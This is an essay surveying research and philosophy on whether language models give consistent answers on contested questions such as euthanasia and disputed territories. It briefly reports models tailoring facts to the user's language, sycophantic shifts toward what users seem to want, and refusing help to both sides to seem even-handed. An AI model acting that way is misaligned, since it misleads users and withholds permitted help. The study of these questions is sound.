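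They asked models to choose between each rung and 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. They posed each choice 20 times, putting each option first half the time. As the human gets happier from the first rung to the seventh, the share of times a model chooses the human over the alligator should never fall. A version of the model GLM-4.5 failed this test, because the share fell between the third and fourth rungs and again between the sixth and seventh.

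On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time, with scores from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when choosing directly between rungs of the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could usually tell which version was better, but didn't reliably act on this when something else was on offer. Larger models did not consistently do better. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

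We should be careful with these scores. A fall from 10 choices out of 20 to 9 counts as a failure, and some neighbouring rungs may be too similar for a model to tell apart. A flat line also passes, so a model that chose the alligator every time would get full marks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were notably flat, and fewer of them showed a reliable upward trend than any other model's. The smallest GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest score but showed such a trend in 86% of cases. The standard of nearly 100% is an ideal of coherence. Ajayi and colleagues did not test people on the ladders, and people would surely fail some of them.

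These studies suggest that the larger models rank very different outcomes fairly consistently, but are much less consistent when outcomes are close in value. Contested questions mostly involve outcomes that are close in value. Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on religion and personal freedom, at around 40%, and suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements among the people who wrote their training text. But only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and three concerned personal freedom, so this is weak evidence.

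### What it takes to believe something

Even perfectly consistent answers would not settle whether a model believes anything, since an encyclopaedia can be consistent too. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for belief that apply to states inside a model and not just to its answers. Accuracy requires the state to generally track the truth on subjects the model is well informed about. Coherence requires the states for related claims to be consistent, so that a model which represents a claim as true represents its denial as false. Uniformity requires the same kind of state to represent truth across subjects, from geography to medicine. Finally, the model has to use the state, so that altering it would alter what the model says or does.

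On a question like euthanasia, accuracy is of little help because we have no agreed answer to check against. The other conditions still apply, and the evidence so far meets them only in part. Mazeika and colleagues' internal measurements suggest that a model contains information about its preferences, but they do not show that it relies on this information when it chooses.

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked 2023 models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings per person. GPT-4 gave the right date 54% of the time overall, but 91% of the time when its answer for a person was the same under every wording. So stable answers were usually a sign that the model had learned the date, and unstable ones often meant that it was making dates up. Jacomy and Borra argue that a person who doesn't know a birth date is usually aware of this,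 whereas the models' ignorance appeared only as inconsistency. They also say that people are often unaware of their own inconsistencies, so the contrast is one of degree. Still, changing answers can mean something different in a machine, because a person who gave three dates for the same birthday would normally say that she was guessing.

Whether inconsistency is a fault in a model at all may depend on how the model was trained. *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), by Thomas Hofweber, Peter Hase and colleagues, argues that coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others. Roughly, a model trained only to predict text does its job well when it continues a conspiracy theorist's essay and a scientist's essay each in the spirit of the original, even if the two continuations contradict each other. Further training that rewards true answers may give a model states whose function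 is to represent how things are. Contradictions between those states would then be failures by the model's own standard, much as contradictory beliefs are for people.

### Models as players of characters

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) offers another way to understand a model's changing answers. It describes a model as playing characters, with many possible characters still open to it at any moment. The paper's example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object at the start and answers every question about it, but a model need not settle on one. If the user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object, and both can fit all the earlier answers.

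On this account, if a model defends euthanasia in one conversation and condemns it in another, this could be like two characters disagreeing, in which case neither has contradicted itself. MINT Lab takes one of its results as strong support for a similar view. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had learned to predict text and had no further training, scored only 10.1% on the ladders, while the finished version scored 79.5% without reasoning. The lab interprets this to mean that a base model combines many possible characters and that further training selects among them. That is plausible, but the researchers scored the base model from its probabilities, which may have exposed tiny dips that a count of 20 choices would hide. The base model's answers were also far from random, since seven numbers in random order would pass only about once in 5,000 attempts.

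The role-play account seems to explain some triggers better than others. Retelling a quarrel from the other person's point of view could easily call up a different character. But replacing "Case 1" with "(A)" seems unlikely to call up a character with different morals, and a simple tendency to pick certain labels is a better explanation. Models also don't play every character well. When Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from the real national answers as the real national answers were from each other. A better prompt reduced this to about twice as far.

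Companies also train their models to present one default character, which is the one most users meet. We can ask whether that character's views are consistent even if the underlying model could play others, just as we can ask whether Sherlock Holmes is consistent without asking what Conan Doyle believed. Because models can role-play, we should be careful about whose inconsistency we have found, but that does not excuse a default character that gives a different view on euthanasia when someone rewords the question.

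### Whether people have a single view either

The argument so far contrasts the model with a person who has one set of beliefs, but many philosophers doubt that people are like that. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to believe three things that cannot all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, that different fragments guided him in different situations, and that the whole inconsistent set never guided him at once. Andy Egan went further in "Seeing and Believing" (2008), arguing that fragmentation can be an advantage. If some of our ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, it may be better that a false belief does not immediately affect all our other beliefs.

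The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that people build their answers to survey questions from whatever considerations happen to come to mind. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in "In-Between Believing" (2001) that there is sometimes no correct yes-or-no answer to whether a person believes something. For example, someone who is slowly forgetting an old friend's surname might recall it in one setting and not in another, and it would be a mistake to insist that she either still knows it or has forgotten it.

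These accounts undermine one step in the case against models, the inference that a model has no beliefs because its answers do not form a single coherent set. The same reasoning would imply that Lewis had no beliefs about Nassau Street. The accounts also suggest that a model that says in 70% of conversations that euthanasia is acceptable might be in between believing and not believing it.

Lewis's fragments and Schwitzgebel's in-between cases do not extend to the label effects. Each of Lewis's fragments was about streets and railways, and he could use each to find his way around Princeton. A tendency to choose (B) is not about pedestrians and gives no guidance on any other question about them. Schwitzgebel's in-between cases also depend on a person having some of the dispositions that normally go with a belief, such as acting on it, feeling surprised if it turns out false, or drawing conclusions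 from it. With a model, we have usually checked only the disposition to give a certain answer.

Suppose a model accepts euthanasia under one format and rejects it under another. If these answers come from two fragments, its answers to related questions in each format should fit the view it gives there. These questions might cover what the law should allow or how a doctor should respond to a dying patient's request. Researchers would have to ask them in separate conversations, so that the first answer could not influence the others. If the related answers changed along with the first, the model would look something like Lewis. If they varied independently, it would be hard to say that the model had even a fragment of a view.

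## The case for a stricter standard for machines

Someone can want more consistent answers from a model without deciding whether it has even a partial view. If a hospital's chatbot tells one family that withdrawing treatment would be wrong and tells another, in the same situation, that it would be right, at least one of them has reason to complain, whatever is happening inside the model. People who hold the third position would set a higher standard for machines even if a model's inconsistency were the same kind as a person's.

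People who favor a stricter standard for machines have four main reasons. One system answers millions of people, so its faults affect more people than any one person's do. Its errors repeat across users because they all consult the same system. Its developers can test and change it in ways that aren't possible with a person. And it bears no responsibility for its answers, so the threats that keep human advisers careful don't work on it. Some of these reasons support a demand for accuracy or openness more than a demand for consistency.

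### Whether unsteady advice changes minds

How much this matters depends on whether people heed what models tell them about contested questions, which Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind.

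A week later they showed these answers to people in the United States who each judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the stranger. Before judging, each participant read one answer, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT, described as an AI chatbot, or to a "moral advisor".

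People who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it, in both versions and whichever advisor the researchers named. In the bridge version, the moral advisor's advice changed the majority's answer. Krügel and colleagues say that naming ChatGPT made almost no difference, but in the bridge version the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), so some people may have discounted the chatbot's advice a little.

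When asked what they would have thought without the advice, 80% of the participants said they would have made the same judgement, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. If people had been able to correct for the advice's influence, those who had read opposite advice would have given similar answers to the first question. Among those who had read ChatGPT's advice, the two groups' answers differed about as much as their original judgements, so they seem to have corrected for almost none of its effect.

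The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They planned this exclusion in advance, but it leaves out people who skim, who may be typical users. They also had no comparison group that went without advice. No participant saw ChatGPT contradict itself, because each read a single answer. The experiment shows that advice influences people. A chatbot that always argued for pushing the stranger would presumably have influenced them just as much, and all in the same direction.

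*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a group that received no advice. In Japan, 111 people answered without advice, and another 1,814 answered after reading advice attributed to ChatGPT or to a human expert. Without advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Advice in either direction shifted answers about diverting the trolley but had no significant effect on answers about pushing the stranger. Ikeda says that only the addition of the no-advice group revealed this lack of effect. That is hard to accept, because Krügel and colleagues found an effect by comparing people who had read opposite advice, and adding a group could not have made it disappear. Differences between the two studies' participants, or between the texts they read, seem more likely to explain the conflicting results.

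Ikeda also asked people to choose between ¥90,000 now and ¥100,000 in a year. They tended to follow the advice, except when ChatGPT recommended the smaller sum. Another question offered a male surgeon with 20 years of experience or a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, 21.6% chose the man. More people chose him when either adviser recommended him, but recommending the woman had little effect, perhaps because most people already preferred her. People who worried about making wrong decisions were more likely to change their answers, but trust in AI made no detectable difference. Ikeda had asked GPT-4 to argue for each option, so despite its title, the study did not test inconsistent advice either.

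Later experiments have found a similar influence. *Justification optional*, a preregistered follow-up with 1,269 people by the same researchers as the 2022 experiment, found that giving reasons did not make people more likely to accept moral advice, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a person. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, found that advice to minimise deaths moved the median judgement from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between a robot adviser and a human one. If a chatbot influences people about as much as a human adviser does, its influence is a reason to be careful with anyone's advice, and a stricter standard for machines needs some further reason.

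### One adviser for millions of people

Reach is an obvious possible reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026), and no human adviser could talk to more than a tiny fraction of that many people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) doubt that reach separates machines from people. They were writing about whether algorithms should have to explain their decisions, but the point applies more generally. A supreme court's rulings bind every citizen, and someone who can deploy an army affects the whole country. They argue that greater reach means higher stakes, and that high stakes call for a strict standard whether a person or a machine is deciding.

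That seems right, but accepting it means accepting most of what the stricter camp wants. If the standard depends on reach, it will be strict for any adviser with hundreds of millions of clients, and all such advisers are currently machines. It would be less strict for a small model that a clinic runs for twenty patients, unless the stakes were high for some other reason.

The worry about repeated errors is different. If 1,000 patients each ask a different doctor a question that one doctor in ten gets wrong, about 100 will get a wrong answer, and any of them who seeks a second opinion will probably get a right one. If all 1,000 ask a model that always gets the question wrong, they will all get a wrong answer, and asking again won't help. If the model instead gets it wrong at random in one conversation out of ten, about 100 patients will get a wrong answer, as with the doctors, and asking again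 will usually reveal that something is wrong.

So random inconsistency makes a single system's errors less alike. Someone who fears repeated errors should want the model to be right, or people to consult several different models, but has no obvious reason to want a fallible model to be more consistent. Similarly, a model that gave the same view on a contested question such as euthanasia in every conversation would push all its users the same way, which might be worse than pushing them in different directions.

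### When the answer depends on who is asking

But much of the inconsistency in models is systematic. If a model's answer depends on some feature of the question, everyone whose question has that feature gets the same answer, and those people may have other things in common. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, studied a case where the feature was the user's language. They took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and asked models which country each one belonged to. They asked in English and in the main languages of the countries claiming the territory, 49 languages in all.

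When asked in Russian, GPT-4 answered that Crimea belonged to Russia, but noted international recognition of Ukraine's claim. When asked in Ukrainian, it answered that Crimea belonged to Ukraine and noted that the annexation was illegal. For territories that Wikipedia listed as controlled by one country, GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in the languages of rival claimants.

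The answer didn't always change with the language. Given the same plain prompt, GPT-4 named the same country in both claimants' languages for Taiwan and for the Golan Heights. These tests used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and instructed it to pick one country every time. The question "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" could be about control or legal title, and someone could consistently say that Russia controls Crimea and that it legally belongs to Ukraine. But the question is equally ambiguous in both languages, so the ambiguity doesn't justify giving Russian speakers one answer and Ukrainian speakers the other. Li and colleagues add that a multilingual person would probably answer consistently, which is plausible, though they did not test any people.

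This can amount to unequal treatment because, when GPT-4's answer depends on the language of the question, two groups receive different accounts of the same fact, and each receives the one its own government prefers. If GPT-4 had instead chosen at random, every user would have had an even chance of reading that Crimea is Russian. That would be a bad way to answer, but no group would have a complaint that the others lacked. When the answer depends on language, neither group can discover the difference without asking in the other's language. Readers of Russian and Ukrainian newspapers also get conflicting accounts, but they know they are reading different newspapers.

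Li and colleagues accept that a model might sensibly adapt to a user's culture in some ways, but they object to it giving users different facts based on what each may want to hear. They liken this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want. An average consistency score could miss this problem, since a model that answers at random might score the same as one whose answers change with the user's language. A strict standard should therefore depend on what the answers vary with, and be strictest when they vary with something like nationality or religion.

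### Testing, altering and holding responsible

This kind of test would be hard to run on a person, because few people speak even three of the languages involved, and anyone who did would remember the question from the last time. With a model, researchers can also try a remedy and then repeat the test. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, and the gap between the controlling country's language and the others fell from 21.6% to 10.2% (as a share of the lower figure). Both answers about Crimea became "Ukraine". But for territories with no single country in control, agreement across languages dropped from 65.6% to 56.3%.

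They also had GPT-4 consider each territory's main religion and language before answering. This produced the most consistent answers of any prompt they tried, but in English GPT-4's agreement with Wikipedia about who controlled each territory fell from 79.5% to 70.8%. So developers may make a model less accurate by making it more consistent.

Philosophers have argued about whether machines should meet a stricter standard because they are easier to inspect and alter, though mostly in connection with transparency. Zerilli and colleagues think critics are unfair to demand to see the inner workings of software that helps decide who gets a loan or parole, because we have never asked this of judges or loan officers. We ask them for reasons, meaning roughly which factors counted and how much. Their reasons may leave out influences they didn't notice, such as a defendant's bad press or an applicant's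 smart clothes. Software can often supply similar reasons. A driver might learn from an insurer's program, for example, that she would have qualified for the cheapest cover if she had driven less at night. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people and software should generally meet the same standard of transparency.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 with two arguments for a double standard. The first uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the aircraft's stability software a wrong reading, and the software pushed the nose down. Investigators most needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Giving the software's "reason", that it "believed" the plane was climbing, would leave this out. People design software and can change it far more easily than they can change a brain, so they bear more responsibility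 for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this makes a stricter standard the default, though other considerations can override it. Their second argument is that some programs rely on combinations of features that have no meaning in ordinary language. Nobody can explain these programs' decisions with reasons that humans would understand, so the only explanation anyone can give is an account of the design.

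In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill also objects to Zerilli and colleagues' reasoning. He argues that even if opaque software is at least as transparent as people, it does not follow that wanting more transparency from it is a mistake. The argument from parity relies on a similar inference, which is no better justified.

Much of this dispute also applies to consistency, and on balance it supports a stricter standard. Zerilli and colleagues themselves accept that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They see no comparable reason for one on transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had claimed that software could be more transparent than people. It is easy to claim that software can be more consistent, since an operator can switch off a model's random draws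 but nobody can remove the randomness from a judge's decisions in the same way. Getting a model to give the same answer when a question is worded differently is much harder, so the exception that Zerilli and colleagues accept supports a stricter standard only as far as developers can meet it.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's point about responsibility also applies here, but developers train a language model on examples and don't write its answers into the design, so they have less control than the engineers who decided how many sensors an aircraft should use. Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument matters less, because testing consistency doesn't require looking inside the model. If anything, it strengthens the case for the tests, since a pattern of answers may be the best evidence available when nobody can make sense of what produced them.

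A model's lack of responsibility is a weaker reason for a stricter standard than it first appears. Unlike a model, a judge who behaves badly risks disgrace or dismissal. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine has no such motives to correct. This is less reassuring about a chatbot whose training may have rewarded it for pleasing users. But the company that trained it does have motives, and a regulator can fine a company. The model's lack of responsibility is a good reason to make someone else answerable for its advice, but it doesn't determine how consistent that advice has to be.

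### Standards that follow the role

People already face strict demands for consistency in some jobs. An examiner should give equally good essays the same mark, and a judge should give similar offenders similar sentences. Nobody expects this of a friend giving a casual opinion. One reply to those who want a stricter standard for machines is therefore that the standard should depend on the role, whether a person or a machine fills it. On this view, a model that marks essays should meet the examiner's standard because it is doing the examiner's job.

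People in these roles often fall well short of the standard. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a "noise audit" at an insurance company, in which underwriters separately set premiums for the same cases. Executives had expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, so if one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, another might set one of $16,700.

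Strictly speaking, this is disagreement rather than inconsistency, since each underwriter might quote the same price every time. But the customer deals with the company, and the company's price depends on which underwriter is available. When experts act for one institution, it is fair to compare the whole institution with a single model. On that comparison, people are less consistent than watching any one of them would suggest.

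Suppose the company replaced its underwriters with a model whose quotes for the same customer typically differed by 20%. Customers would be better off, but 20% might still be too much. The executives had assumed that differences of about 10% were normal, and they might reasonably make that the target for both the model and the staff. But a developer can fix a fault in the model for every customer at once, whereas the company would have to train and check its underwriters one by one. Because the model and the staff do the same job, we can set the same target for both, yet still be less forgiving of a machine that misses it. In practice, this is close to what supporters of a stricter standard want.

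The argument from roles is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because it is often unclear which role they are in. A student who asks whether euthanasia is acceptable may want an opinion to argue with, while a dying man's daughter who asks the same question may be about to act on the answer. A human adviser would usually know which one they were talking to. If the model cannot distinguish the two, the cautious policy is to apply the standard for the more serious case, but that would make it dull for the student to talk to.

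### What developers test

On political questions, developers have largely chosen to have their models act roughly as impartial officials. They also have commercial reasons to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies faced the Trump administration's new procurement rules and complaints of bias that could threaten their business.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built on pairs of prompts that ask for help with the same topic from opposite political sides, such as essays supporting each party's healthcare policy. A second model judges whether the two replies are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for its Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.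 Anthropic also measured how often models refused to help, because a model could treat both sides equally by helping neither. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an Anthropic model was grading its own answers and those of its competitors. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two models could agree because they share a bias, so this is better evidence that the grading was consistent than that it was fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for a pleasant, neutral reply that had not done what the user asked. The comparison between companies is also rough, because some models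 ran with their developer's standing instructions and others without, and Anthropic says that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

A model does well on this test by writing two good essays with opposite conclusions. The test requires equal treatment of the two sides, which is the consistency we expect of an official, and a model with no political views could get full marks. The test would not detect a model that changed its own answer on euthanasia when someone added "in your view". Anthropic partly avoids that problem by training Claude not to volunteer opinions on such subjects. Krügel and colleagues had similarly recommended that chatbots decline to take a moral stance and ideally set out the arguments on both sides. They also warned that everyday dilemmas are subtle and that a chatbot may not recognise one.

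OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing for changes under rewording. It asks five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The five are not paraphrases, but OpenAI's principle is that a reply's tone may change to match the user's, while its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same. A grading model scores each reply for bias from 0 (least) to 1 (most), based on five faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or leaving out one side. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which, o3, scored 0.138.

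OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. For a human adviser, one lapse in 10,000 replies would be an excellent record. But if ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users each received one reply, that rate would mean up to 90,000 biased replies a week. The estimate covers all replies, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so the rate in political conversations must be higher.

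## The case that consistency is the wrong test for contested questions

If a chatbot told every user, in every language and wording, that euthanasia is always wrong, it would pass every consistency test described so far. Yet many people, including some who agree with it, would think it a poor adviser on the subject. People who take the fourth position conclude that these tests measure the wrong thing. An adviser can be consistently mistaken or one-sided, so consistency isn't enough for good judgement, and they add that good judgement doesn't always require it. They apply this to people as much as to machines, so they care little which is more consistent.

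Almost everyone accepts that consistent people can be wrong. A more surprising claim is that a sensible person's beliefs might contradict each other, and the best-known argument for it is about the prefaces of books.

### An author who expects mistakes

In 1952 Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface of a mathematics textbook for the errors in it. He presumably believed each statement in the book, but he also believed that at least one of them was false. D. C. Makinson pointed out in 1965 that these beliefs were inconsistent, although Wilder seems to have been reasonable to hold them. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* adds that a 1982 reprint of the book had three pages of corrections.

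Some numbers show why both beliefs can be reasonable. If an author makes 300 independent claims and is 99% sure of each, the probability that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake, and she should expect three. To make her beliefs consistent, she would have to withdraw either the apology, which would be arrogant, or some claims that she has good reason to believe. (Independence matters here. If all the claims came from one source and stood or fell together, the chance of a faultless book could be as high as 99%.)

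The paradox depends on the principle that someone who rationally believes two things separately can also rationally believe them together. Henry Kyburg had already rejected this principle in 1961, because of lotteries. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they will all lose. He concluded that we may hold a set of beliefs that can't all be true, as long as we don't believe any single contradiction. But Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, argues that the author can state both of her beliefs in a way that removes the inconsistency.

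Even if Kyburg is right, he excuses much less inconsistency between two claims than among hundreds. When some claims cannot all be true, at least one is false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. For two claims, the average doubt must be at least 50%, so nobody can reasonably be confident of both. For the 300 claims and the apology, the average doubt has to be only about 0.3%, and the author's is about 1%. So the paradox could excuse a person or a model whose answers to several hundred moral questions conflict somewhere, but not one that says both that euthanasia is always wrong and that it is right for a dying patient.

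The author's degrees of confidence still obey the rules of probability, so she meets one coherence norm. Her case is an argument against requiring all the statements she would agree with to be consistent, but not against every requirement that her opinions fit together.

### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

The philosopher Niko Kolodny rejects the more general demand too, arguing in *Why be rational?* (2005) that we have no general reason to obey requirements of this kind. Suppose a woman believes that most patients who request euthanasia are in uncontrolled pain, and also that few of them are. The evidence will support at most one of these beliefs. If she follows it, she will give up at least one of them, and the conflict will disappear without her having tried to be coherent. If she had cared only about coherence, she could just as well have given up a true belief and kept the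 false one.

Kolodny thinks we feel pressure to be coherent because of what we believe about our reasons. Someone who thinks the evidence supports a claim will naturally feel that she ought to believe it. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he calls the idea that coherence itself makes demands on us the "Myth of Formal Coherence". On his view, if a model changes its answer when a question is reworded, any error lies in an answer that goes against the reasons, not in the inconsistency itself. We have to look at the reasons to find out which answer that is.

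*Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications* (Daoust 2020) sets out a reply to Kolodny that accepts his assumption that only true and false beliefs matter. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 2. Someone who believes both that legal euthanasia reduces suffering and that it does not is certain to have one true belief and one false one, so she scores −1. She would score 0 if she believed neither, so she would do better to have no opinion, whatever the facts about euthanasia are. The argument requires that a false belief lose more points than a true one earns. This seems right, because otherwise it would be no mistake to believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails.

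Daoust thinks this gives us a reason to avoid inconsistency, but doesn't imply that we have a reason to be consistent. The same scores show why. Someone who holds just one belief about euthanasia and suffering is consistent, but if that belief is false she scores −2, which is worse than the woman who contradicts herself. The book's author, although inconsistent, can expect 291 points for believing her 300 claims (297 for the true ones, less 6 for the false ones) and would get nothing for abandoning them all.

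Alex Worsnip defends coherence more directly in his 2021 book *Fitting Things Together*. According to Way's (2022) review of the same name, Worsnip treats coherence as a form of rationality in its own right, separate from responding well to evidence. He starts by observing that it is hard to imagine someone keeping two contradictory beliefs while fully aware of both. He therefore counts a set of attitudes as incoherent if part of having them is a tendency to give up at least one on becoming conscious of them all at once.

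Worsnip also thinks coherence has a role when we are making up our minds. We treat whether euthanasia is acceptable and whether it is unacceptable as one question, and Worsnip suggests that we do so because it would be incoherent to answer yes to both. Way thinks there may be a simpler explanation. Someone wondering who will win the World Cup doesn't consider believing that both Brazil and France will win, because only one team can. She can respond to that fact about football without thinking about coherence.

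Way's explanation is convincing for questions of fact. But it depends on there being a fact that prevents both answers from being true, and philosophers disagree about whether questions of value always have one. Worsnip's norm applies to attitudes that someone holds at the same time. A person who accepts and rejects euthanasia in the same moment violates the norm, but it is less clear what the norm implies about someone who accepts euthanasia in spring and rejects it in winter, or about a model that gives its two answers in separate conversations.

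Avoiding contradiction may not be enough for coherence. Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue in *Coherence and Incoherence* that we need to distinguish attitudes that support each other from ones that are merely unrelated. A person with randomly chosen opinions about euthanasia, tariffs and zoos would probably never contradict herself, but her opinions wouldn't form an overall view. Most tests of models check only for contradictory answers, so they would miss this lack of connection.

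### When the evidence allows two answers

Two doctors could read the same studies of countries where euthanasia is legal and disagree about whether the safeguards protect vulnerable patients. Permissivism is the view that both may be reasonable, because one body of evidence can support more than one answer. If that is right, their disagreement need not mean that either has made a mistake, and the same is true of a disagreement between a doctor and a model.

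One doctor who gives both answers is harder to excuse. She can't reasonably hold them together, even if the evidence permits each separately. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *The Normativity of Rationality*, treats such cases as a powerful challenge to Benjamin Kiesewetter's attempt to explain the apparent force of coherence norms by our reasons for particular attitudes. Kolodny faces a similar problem. If the evidence permits each belief, it doesn't seem to explain on its own what is wrong with holding both.

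Permissivism offers little excuse for a doctor who switches between the answers, even though she never holds both at once. Permissivists often explain reasonable disagreement by differences in people's standards. One doctor may worry more about believing something false, for example, and another about missing something true. People tend to keep such standards for a long time, and rewording a question doesn't alter them. If a doctor trusted the safeguards under one wording and not under another, the change in wording would be a poor reason for the change in her answer. If she thinks the evidence permits both conclusions, she can say so each time. A model could do the same, instead of telling 70% of its users one thing and 30% the other.

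### Values that conflict

Coherence is most useful where the truths about a subject fit together. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) borrows the example of a grid of nine squares with a single cross in it. If you know the cross is in the middle row, but not in that row's right-hand square, you can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. A detective can catch lying witnesses in a similar way, because their story will eventually conflict with something she knows. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that models might overcome gaps and errors in their training text in the same way, because truths belong to a connected "web" and lies don't fit into it.

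Queloz doubts that this will work for questions of value. He relies on value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values, that they often conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking can settle the conflicts. Suppose that mercy gives a doctor a reason to end a patient's life and her duty not to kill gives her a reason to refuse. If two maps disagree about whether Paris is west of Prague, one is wrong, but the doctor may be right about both reasons. She has to judge which is more important for this patient, and she may still regret what she gave up. A conflict is therefore not always a sign of error. Queloz warns that researchers who filter out conflicts to make a model's values consistent may make its picture of human values less accurate.

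Pluralism is contested. Utilitarians, for example, think that apparently different values are all versions of one value, which would make the conflicts solvable at least in principle. Even if pluralism is true, it doesn't excuse every change of answer. "Mercy favours it" and "the duty not to kill opposes it" are compatible, because each describes one consideration, but "on balance she should do it" and "on balance she should not" are much harder to reconcile. Pluralists think the balance depends on the details of the situation, and rewording the question doesn't change them. So Queloz's argument supports describing both considerations every time, but not recommending euthanasia in one wording and opposing it in the next.

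He also thinks the final judgement belongs to the person who has to act. His example is someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. Each may be better in some ways without either being better overall, and the philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par". The person has to decide what matters most to her. A model can help by reminding her of considerations she has missed, but it can't make that judgement for her.

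Sorensen and colleagues built a model for this kind of help in 2024. As Queloz describes it, they worried that models trained on vast amounts of text would average out the conflicts between values. They compiled ValuePrism, a dataset of about 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties, each connected to one of 31,000 situations people had described, and trained a model called Kaleido on it. Given "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", Kaleido generates 100 considerations, such as honesty and the friend's well-being. It discards irrelevant and repeated ones, scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support or oppose the lie, and explains how each applies. But GPT-4 wrote the values in the dataset, so the relevance scores mostly reflect what GPT-4 was likely to mention, which may differ from what people find important.

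A model can represent several views like this without being inconsistent, since it should list much the same considerations however the user words the question. Its answers should vary between conversations only in special cases, such as simulating a population. A model imitating randomly chosen Americans, for example, should give conflicting answers about doctor-assisted death roughly as often as Americans disagree with each other, and it should reproduce their framing effects. The answers shouldn't vary this way when someone asks the model for advice, because she hasn't asked for the opinion of a randomly chosen American.

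### Whether consistent answers are better answers

If consistency reliably went with good judgement, the philosophical objections might not matter much in practice. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this for agents, models that work through a task in steps using tools such as search. Four models each answered 200 factual questions ten times, and Mehta counted the different sequences of steps they took on each question. Depending on the model, answers were right 82–87% of the time on questions where it used no more than two sequences, but only 41–65% of the time where it used four or more. So consistency was a good sign overall, though this was consistency in the steps taken and not only in the answer.

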